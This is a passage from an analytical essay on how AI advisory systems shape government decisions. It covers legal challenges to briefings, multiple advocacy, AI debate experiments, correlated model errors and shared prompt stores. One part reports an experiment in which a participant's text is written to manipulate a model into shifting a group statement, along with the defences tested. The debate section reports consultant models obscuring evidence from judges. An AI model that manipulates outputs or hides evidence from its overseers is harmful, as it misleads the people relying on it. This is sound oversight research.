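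In her narrower opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that the regulator did not have to study harms from drilling and refining because it could not lawfully have refused the railway on those grounds. For an advisory system, this is a clearer limit than distance or time, since a council gains little from a forecast it has no power to act on. But it could also hide a problem that someone else should know about. If every agency studies only the effects it can control, the combined emissions from the railway, the wells and the refineries may go uncounted.

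Judges' deference to the agency is a greater risk if other countries or councils copy the model. An agency's choice of scope may reflect expert judgment, but it is also what critics of framing power want to contest. If judges defer almost completely, critics may get a hearing on the list but have no real chance of changing it. A modest version for AI advice could require a council to publish the headings before using the system, invite additions and give a reason for each one it refuses. Courts would check that the council had given a reason, without judging whether it was the best one.

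### Can anyone challenge a briefing?

The SCHUFA applicant could sue because the score was about her. The depot page contains no personal data and doesn't refuse anyone anything, so Article 22 does not apply. The AI Act's listed uses also don't include advising councils on land use. A briefing that persuades a minister to close a flood-insurance scheme might affect a million people, none of whom would have a right to an explanation under these laws.

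Affected people can sometimes use ordinary administrative law to contest the framing. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had to decide whether to grant land. A mining company had told his predecessors in writing that the official report underestimated the harm to its interests, because the land held a valuable uranium deposit. The department's summary for the new minister did not mention this. The High Court of Australia accepted that ministers have to rely on summaries. But it held that when a summary leaves out an important fact that the law requires the minister to consider, he has not considered it, and his decision is invalid.

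The same reasoning would apply if software had written the summary, because the case did not depend on who left out the fact or why. English courts can also quash a planning permission if an official's report seriously misled the councillors who granted it. Residents of Mill Lane might therefore have a good case if the council had relied on the depot page to grant planning permission.

These cases help only where the law already requires officials to consider the missing fact. Ministers choosing between general policies are often free to decide what is relevant. The challenger also has to find out what the briefing said, usually within a short deadline and often from a government that wants to keep it confidential. The mining company knew what it had written to the earlier ministers and could prove that the summary omitted it. A tenant who has never written to anyone would find it much harder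 to show what a briefing should have said about her.

### Justifying a whole system in public

Some philosophers would give the public as a whole a right to an explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that when computer systems help to govern people, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power are governing legitimately and with proper authority. On this view, officials owe the public an explanation even when they have treated each individual correctly.

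The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk makes the most developed proposal of this kind in *Beyond Transparency*. She distinguishes five things that officials could justify: the result in one case, the rule that produced it, the goal the system optimises, how well its designers trained it for that goal, and its effects across society. Most existing explanations deal with the first two. Under her "system-level justification", officials would have to defend the other three in public by appealing to political values that citizens can accept or reject.

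The hospital software predicted cost instead of illness. A patient could have been told correctly that her score was low because her past care had been cheap, and she could have raised it by spending more. Justifying the whole system would have required someone to explain publicly why a programme for sick people selected patients by their predicted cost.

Pamuk also criticizes explanations that tell people what to change, the kind that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests might be enough. These can help, but they give the system more power over how people live. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents they can keep their child if they move home or get mental health treatment. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to judge whether the advice made sense. She sees a different drawback in technical disclosure, because ordinary citizens need experts to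 interpret it, and those experts often work for the companies that sell the systems.

Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that assigned British school-leavers' grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. It used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils, and almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk says the algorithm broke no law and had proper authorisation, so it would have passed Lazar's procedural tests. But once officials explained that they had designed it to prevent grade inflation and preserve past patterns, the public could see why it held back strong pupils at weaker schools. After protests, the government abandoned the grades, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's top civil servant lost their jobs.

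The case supports her argument less than she suggests. Students already had their teachers' predictions to compare with the algorithm's grades, and thousands received bad news on the same morning. They would probably have protested even if officials had never justified the algorithm, although knowing its purpose helped them direct their anger. People affected by a briefing rarely have a second version to compare it with, and they rarely all learn the result on the same day.

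Pamuk's American example shows that openness alone may not be enough. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a child-protection score much like Colorado's. The county published its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch its staff at work. Academics still disagree about whether the tool treats Black and poor families unfairly. Pamuk argues that county officials never defended their goals and compromises in a public forum that the affected families could reach.

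She acknowledges that system-level justification depends on a critical audience, ways to punish officials and a political culture in which accountability works. Because it comes after the choices have been made, she thinks a fully democratic system would also need public involvement in design. Justification has two further limits for advisory systems. Officials who write it can leave out the choices they would rather not defend, so it should come with a complete list of what the system calculates and shows. Many systems also have no official goal. A civil servant who pastes a report into a general chatbot has not chosen a target or a template, so there may be nobody who can explain why the summary dropped a paragraph. The department could at most justify its decision to let staff use chatbots this way.

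### Delay and the well-organised

Every right to contest a decision gives someone a way to delay it. The White House office that oversaw environmental review reported in 2020 that full environmental impact statements took four and a half years on average. Congress responded in 2023 by generally limiting them to two years and 150 pages, with longer limits for complex cases. Delay also harms asylum seekers and families waiting for a flat, whose complaints about it are less likely to be heard.

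There is good evidence that people who turn up to planning meetings are unrepresentative. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of these meetings in nearly 100 cities and towns around Boston. The people who spoke were older, more often male and much more likely to own their homes than other voters. About 15 per cent supported the proposed housing and more than 60 per cent opposed it. If anyone could stop the depot vote by naming a missing consequence, one obstructive neighbour on Mill Lane could keep the site empty for years.

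The objection is a strong reason not to give every critic a veto, but a weaker reason to refuse them a hearing. Well-organised people can already phone a councillor or hire a consultant, so they depend least on a formal procedure. Requiring the council to reply to a proposed heading within 30 days would delay a decision far less than a lawsuit over the result, and the requirement would apply only when the council adopts or changes the template. Everyone whose case later goes through that template would benefit, including people who never complained. The council could also ask a random sample of residents and people on the housing list to review the draft headings, and pay them for their time.

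Courts can also reduce delay by matching the remedy to the omission. *Seven County* lets an approval stand if the missing analysis would not have changed it. That is reasonable when the agency has examined the missing material and explains why it makes no difference, but less so when nobody has examined it. If the council never commissioned a flood estimate, it can only guess that the estimate would have made no difference. A judge could leave the vote in place for a month while the council gets the estimate, and require a new vote only if the estimate shows a serious risk.

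Asylum claimants can already correct the interview record, so the easiest improvement would be to send them the AI summary with it. The woman whom the police arrested twice would notice at once that the explanation was missing. She would need a translation and perhaps a lawyer. Some claimants have neither, so the Home Office would have to provide at least the translation. Reading two pages might take her representative ten minutes, less than half the time the tool saved per case in the pilot.

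## Can framing power be divided among several hands?

A claimant who reads the summary of her own interview can correct an adviser's omissions. Another way to limit framing power is to divide it among several advisers. Governments tried this with human advisers long before AI, and economists have found some of the conditions under which it should work.

### Organised disagreement

Alexander George, an American political scientist, studied how presidents decided whether to intervene abroad. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that a leader should hear organised cases for competing options before choosing. The leader makes sure that every serious option has an advocate, compensates advocates who have fewer resources than their rivals, and watches for nine types of malfunction that George identified in the process. A custodian, who for an American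 president would be the national security adviser, manages this on the leader's behalf. George thought the custodian should not also recommend policies, defend them in public or carry them out, because someone who controls which advice gets through has a reason to favour his own.

The leader gains power under this arrangement, mostly at the expense of whichever department used to write the only briefing. The usual evidence compares two decisions on Vietnam. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) contrasts Eisenhower, who had his officials debate in front of him and decided in 1954 not to send ground troops, with Johnson, who discouraged debate and escalated in 1965. The two presidents faced different wars, so the contrast cannot show that debate made the difference. A note in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* weakens this evidence further, because it reports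 that the arguments of 1954 were unusually vigorous but that no participant had an adequate analysis to support his.

*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of three decades of research, concluded that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them unevenly, which made them hard to evaluate.

Multiple advocacy can fail while appearing to work. Officials can offer the leader "straw man" options that make their favourite look moderate. Dissenters may also be punished. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly tried to stop the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner discussions for months. Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but had given little attention to where the custodian would get the power to perform it. He also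 quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, who observed that a president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between advisers, and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake. AI advocates would have an advantage here, since nobody has to spare a model's feelings and a model has no career to protect.

One of George's examples shows that a nondecision can end without rival advocates. In the late 1960s, only the US Army really wanted to keep biological weapons, but the question never reached the president because neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. President Nixon's staff then began requiring departments to submit formal studies of the options. Destler says this requirement played an important part in Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons.

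### When competition brings out the facts

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example convicted 60 of every 100 defendants, though only 30 were guilty, because the prosecutor controlled the evidence. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants as few convictions as possible can order any test the prosecutor can, and both must report the results honestly. If the judge is about to convict a group that includes some innocent people, the defence gains by ordering a test that clears them. If she is about to acquit a group that includes some guilty people, the prosecutor gains by ordering a test that picks them out. One side or the other therefore has a reason to order another test until the judge knows who is guilty.

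| Who controls the tests | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One prosecutor | 60 | 70 |
| Two prosecutors who both want convictions | Possibly still 60 | Possibly still 70 |
| A prosecutor and a defence lawyer with equal access | 30 | 100 |

The second row shows why the number of advisers matters less than whether they want different things. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, prove that, in general, competition between advisers can increase or reduce the information they reveal. They also identify the condition under which competing advisers never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever each of them wants. Roughly, each adviser must be able to add any information that the group as a whole could have produced. The witness in the earlier example did not meet this condition because she could clear only half of the innocent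 defendants, so the prosecutor could plan around her. For a council, the condition means that a critic of a housing scheme needs the same site data as the developer and enough money to commission a survey.

Even ideal competition between advisers can leave an option off the agenda. If the council appoints one adviser to argue for Plan One and another for Plan Two, the second will bring up the rainwater because it counts against Plan One. Neither has any reason to mention converting the depot, which competes with both plans. The council would have to appoint a third adviser to argue for conversion, which it could do only if it had already thought of that option. The lawyers in the example also know which tests exist, whereas an adviser may leave out drainage because it never considered it. A rival could correct that omission only if the rival had considered drainage.

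### AI debates before a judge

AI safety researchers have built a version of this contest to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half of the time. Judges in these experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a rival has a reason to expose.

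*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, over three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

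| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges' votes combined | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three debate gains were statistically significant, and the consultant's small loss was not. But the judges who read a debate started well below 50 per cent, so they would have improved by about nine points even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing at random. The people who heard a consultant started at 51 per cent, so guessing would not have raised their score. With roughly 90 individual judges, a final score of 57.6 per cent also isn't clearly better than chance. The combined votes are more encouraging. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other afterwards made no measurable difference.

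AI judges gained much less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of copies of one model, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than incorrect minorities corrected themselves. A council that had a model judge the debate to save time would therefore lose most of the benefit.

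Debate may also work less well as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight methods. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

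Debate has a narrower limit as a way to divide framing power. Carro and colleagues wrote the two statements, so the judges decided only which was true, much as the councillors decided only between Plan One and Plan Two. Both debaters were also the same model, so neither could supply a fact that the model had never learned. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debate that ends in the right verdict leaves the debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

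### Do several models give independent views?

Using models from different companies helps less with that last problem than one would expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

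These studies measured wrong answers on tests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues came closer to studying omissions in open-ended answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Models might well converge in the same way when asked for options for a disused bus depot, though nobody seems to have measured this.

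A second or third opinion is worth much less when the models share gaps. Suppose each of three models has a 20 per cent chance of leaving drainage out. If the omissions are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If a shared gap accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, the figure rises to about 15 per cent, and the council would have paid for three reports to reduce its risk by only a quarter. It would probably do better to give one model three sets of source material, such as the planning file, the insurers' flood claims and the residents' letters, because the sources differ more than the models do.

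### Writing the rules together

A council can also keep one system and share control of its instructions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a small model on it. About half of the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable.

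Participants gained some influence over the rules, but the organisers decided how to count support. They left out statements that split the participants into two camps, for example on whether AI should put the common good above individual rights. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it keeps the most contested questions out of the document. The experiment also did not give the public a lasting role. OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people on its own rules in 2025, then adopted some of their suggested changes and declined or postponed others. Anthropic's staff wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

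Cities could do this for the prompts their own departments use, such as the one that gave the depot page its four headings. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a public store of prompts that records who wrote each one, for which place, in support of which value, and every later change. The store could run in three ways. In the open version, anyone with an account can propose a prompt. In the curated version, maintainers check proposals against published rules and make sure that different groups are represented. The third version adds a veto, which lets an organisation representing a minority suspend a prompt until reviewers have dealt with its objection. A residents' group from Mill Lane could use that veto to suspend the four-heading template until reviewers explained why it had no fifth heading.

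Community groups in Montréal wrote 443 prompts for a pilot. Mushkani then gave a model 50 short dilemmas about streets and public space. The model recommended a compromise in 24 per cent of the dilemmas with one author's prompt and in 48 to 52 per cent with prompts from the shared store. Twelve raters from six groups scored how acceptable the answers were to their own group, and the average was 5.5 out of 7 under the veto system, compared with 4.4 for the single author.

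The pilot supports the claim that whoever writes the prompt can move the recommendations, since the model and the dilemmas stayed the same. It is weak evidence that the shared prompts were better, because the comparison prompt was deliberately opinionated, there were only two raters per group, and a compromise between a good plan and a bad one may be worse than the good plan. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, accepts much of this, calling the pilot an illustration and the rate of compromise a description, not a goal. The newer paper also changes the category names from left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral answers to answers that favour cars, answers that favour walking, cycling and public transport, and mixed answers. The percentages have not changed, but a reader might draw quite different conclusions from them.

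Well-organised groups could take over a shared store as easily as they can take over a planning meeting. Mushkani suggests quotas, rotating maintainers and the minority veto as safeguards against this. The pilot also shows how hard it is to recruit widely: words relating to Indigenous or LGBTQ+ people appeared in only about 1 per cent of the prompts.

### Statements that AI drafts for a group

In a third form of sharing, citizens supply the content and AI combines it. A British experiment in 2023 put people into groups of about five to discuss questions such as the minimum wage. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted group statements, the members criticised them, and the group chose a final version. According to Gudiño-Rosero's Toulouse doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's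 56 per cent of the time and thought they reflected minority views better.

This arrangement takes power from the mediator and is meant to give it to the group. The thesis tests whether one member can seize it. Gudiño-Rosero took opinions from the British experiment on 62 policy questions and replaced one participant's text in each group with a text written to manipulate the model. He then checked whether the group's statement still took the same position: for the policy, against it or undecided. These are the results for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each row adding a defence to the row above:

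| Defence | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| Software reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training makes the model count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

Groups with evenly divided opinions were the easiest to redirect. When the manipulative text supported the policy, 79 per cent of undecided statements moved to agreement, compared with 58 per cent of statements that had opposed the policy. A city would be most likely to want help finding a consensus when opinion is evenly divided.

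In the second row, the detector caught over 99 per cent of the manipulative texts, yet nearly half of the statements were still wrong. Much of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the model misunderstanding what the other participants had said, which would be a problem even in an honest group. That may be a weakness of small models, since all seven that Gudiño-Rosero tested were small or lightweight. The attacks were also fairly simple.

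Even with no attack, the full set of defences changed the position of about 15 per cent of statements. It also teaches the model to follow the majority, although a group statement is partly meant to find wording that the minority can accept. When software reduces a participant's paragraph to a few reasons, it may drop the reservation she cared about most. It would be safer to show every participant the draft beside all the original opinions before anyone adopts it.

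### Leaving the criteria to the user

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, wants to give control to the individual user. People who refuse AI help, he argues, may find modern life too complicated to act effectively in, while people who accept it may let someone else's framing run their lives. He proposes assistants that, like Socrates, ask questions that help users examine their own judgments without steering them towards an answer chosen in advance.

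The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that some framing is inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some form. Koralus replies that many equivalent ways of presenting a choice lead to about the same decisions, and cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence for "nudges" after correcting for unpublished studies. The reply is good, but if rewording has so little effect, an AI system that merely rewords people's choices is less of a threat than Koralus fears. Omission is more dangerous, because a description without the rainwater isn't equivalent to one with it.

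In the flood example, such an assistant would list the effects it can calculate, ask the councillor which ones should count, and then tell her which answers change the result. Relocation comes first whenever habitat counts, whatever else she includes. She could therefore concentrate on whether habitat should count instead of reading eight rankings, and she would choose the criteria herself.

Koralus offers an argument but no trial, and the restaurant assistant in Banchio and colleagues' model illustrates how questions can steer people too. The councillor would need to see the full list of effects before answering any questions, and even then she could choose only from effects that somebody had put on it. Her control also wouldn't help Mill Lane if she decided that its cellars don't count.

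Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an organisation another kind of control. A council can keep one version for years, rerun old questions on it and change its instructions, and a foreign supplier cannot withdraw it. But the model still has whatever gaps its training left. Public ownership doesn't remove them either. Gudiño-Rosero tested Apertus, a model from Switzerland's public universities, and found that, like the other models tested, it was easier to manipulate when opinions were evenly divided. A government that owns the model its voters consult would also have an interest in the model's answers about the government.

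A right to choose one's adviser would avoid that conflict. European law already takes a small step in this direction by requiring the largest online platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling the user. But choice works badly if people can't see what each adviser leaves out, because they may pick the one that agrees with them. It should work better in a group, because if nine councillors use several advisers, one councillor may arrive with a fact that the others lack. An asylum claimant would gain nothing, since the caseworker chooses the tool that summarises her interview.

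### Who writes the final summary?

Each of these arrangements moves some framing power, but somebody still makes a selection at the end.

| Arrangement | Who gains | Who still sets part of the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple advocacy | The leader | Whoever appoints the advocates |
| AI debate | The judge | Whoever writes the question and the two answers |
| Shared prompts | Groups that take part | The maintainers |
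| AI-drafted statements | The participants | Whoever chooses the question and the model |
| Questions to the user | The user | Whoever lists the effects |

More advisers also mean more to read. If five systems each write eight pages about the depot, few councillors will read all 40, and someone will produce a two-page digest. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning about overload, the councillors will then approve more of what they haven't checked, and the digest's author will hold much of the power that the council meant to divide. George's rule that the custodian should not also be an advocate also applies to software, so a system that argues for a plan should not summarise the arguments against it.

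There is a good case for having one accountable adviser instead. Suppose the council pays a single office to write the page. The office publishes its headings, records every heading it refused, signs the result and has to explain its choices when the cellars flood. The Congressional Budget Office works somewhat like this, and people could argue about its baselines because everyone knew which ones it had used. If nine councillors each consult a private chatbot and keep no record, their sources may be more varied, but nobody can find out afterwards why none of them heard about Mill Lane.

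A single office's mistakes reach every decision, and the people who appoint it may come to control it. Rival advisers are therefore justified when a decision is large, the sides want different things and both can get at the evidence. Most council business doesn't meet those conditions, so for ordinary decisions the council could keep one accountable adviser and reserve half a page of the report for affected residents, which the adviser may answer but not edit. Half a page adds little to a councillor's reading, and it gives residents enough room to point out that the cellars on Mill Lane already flood.
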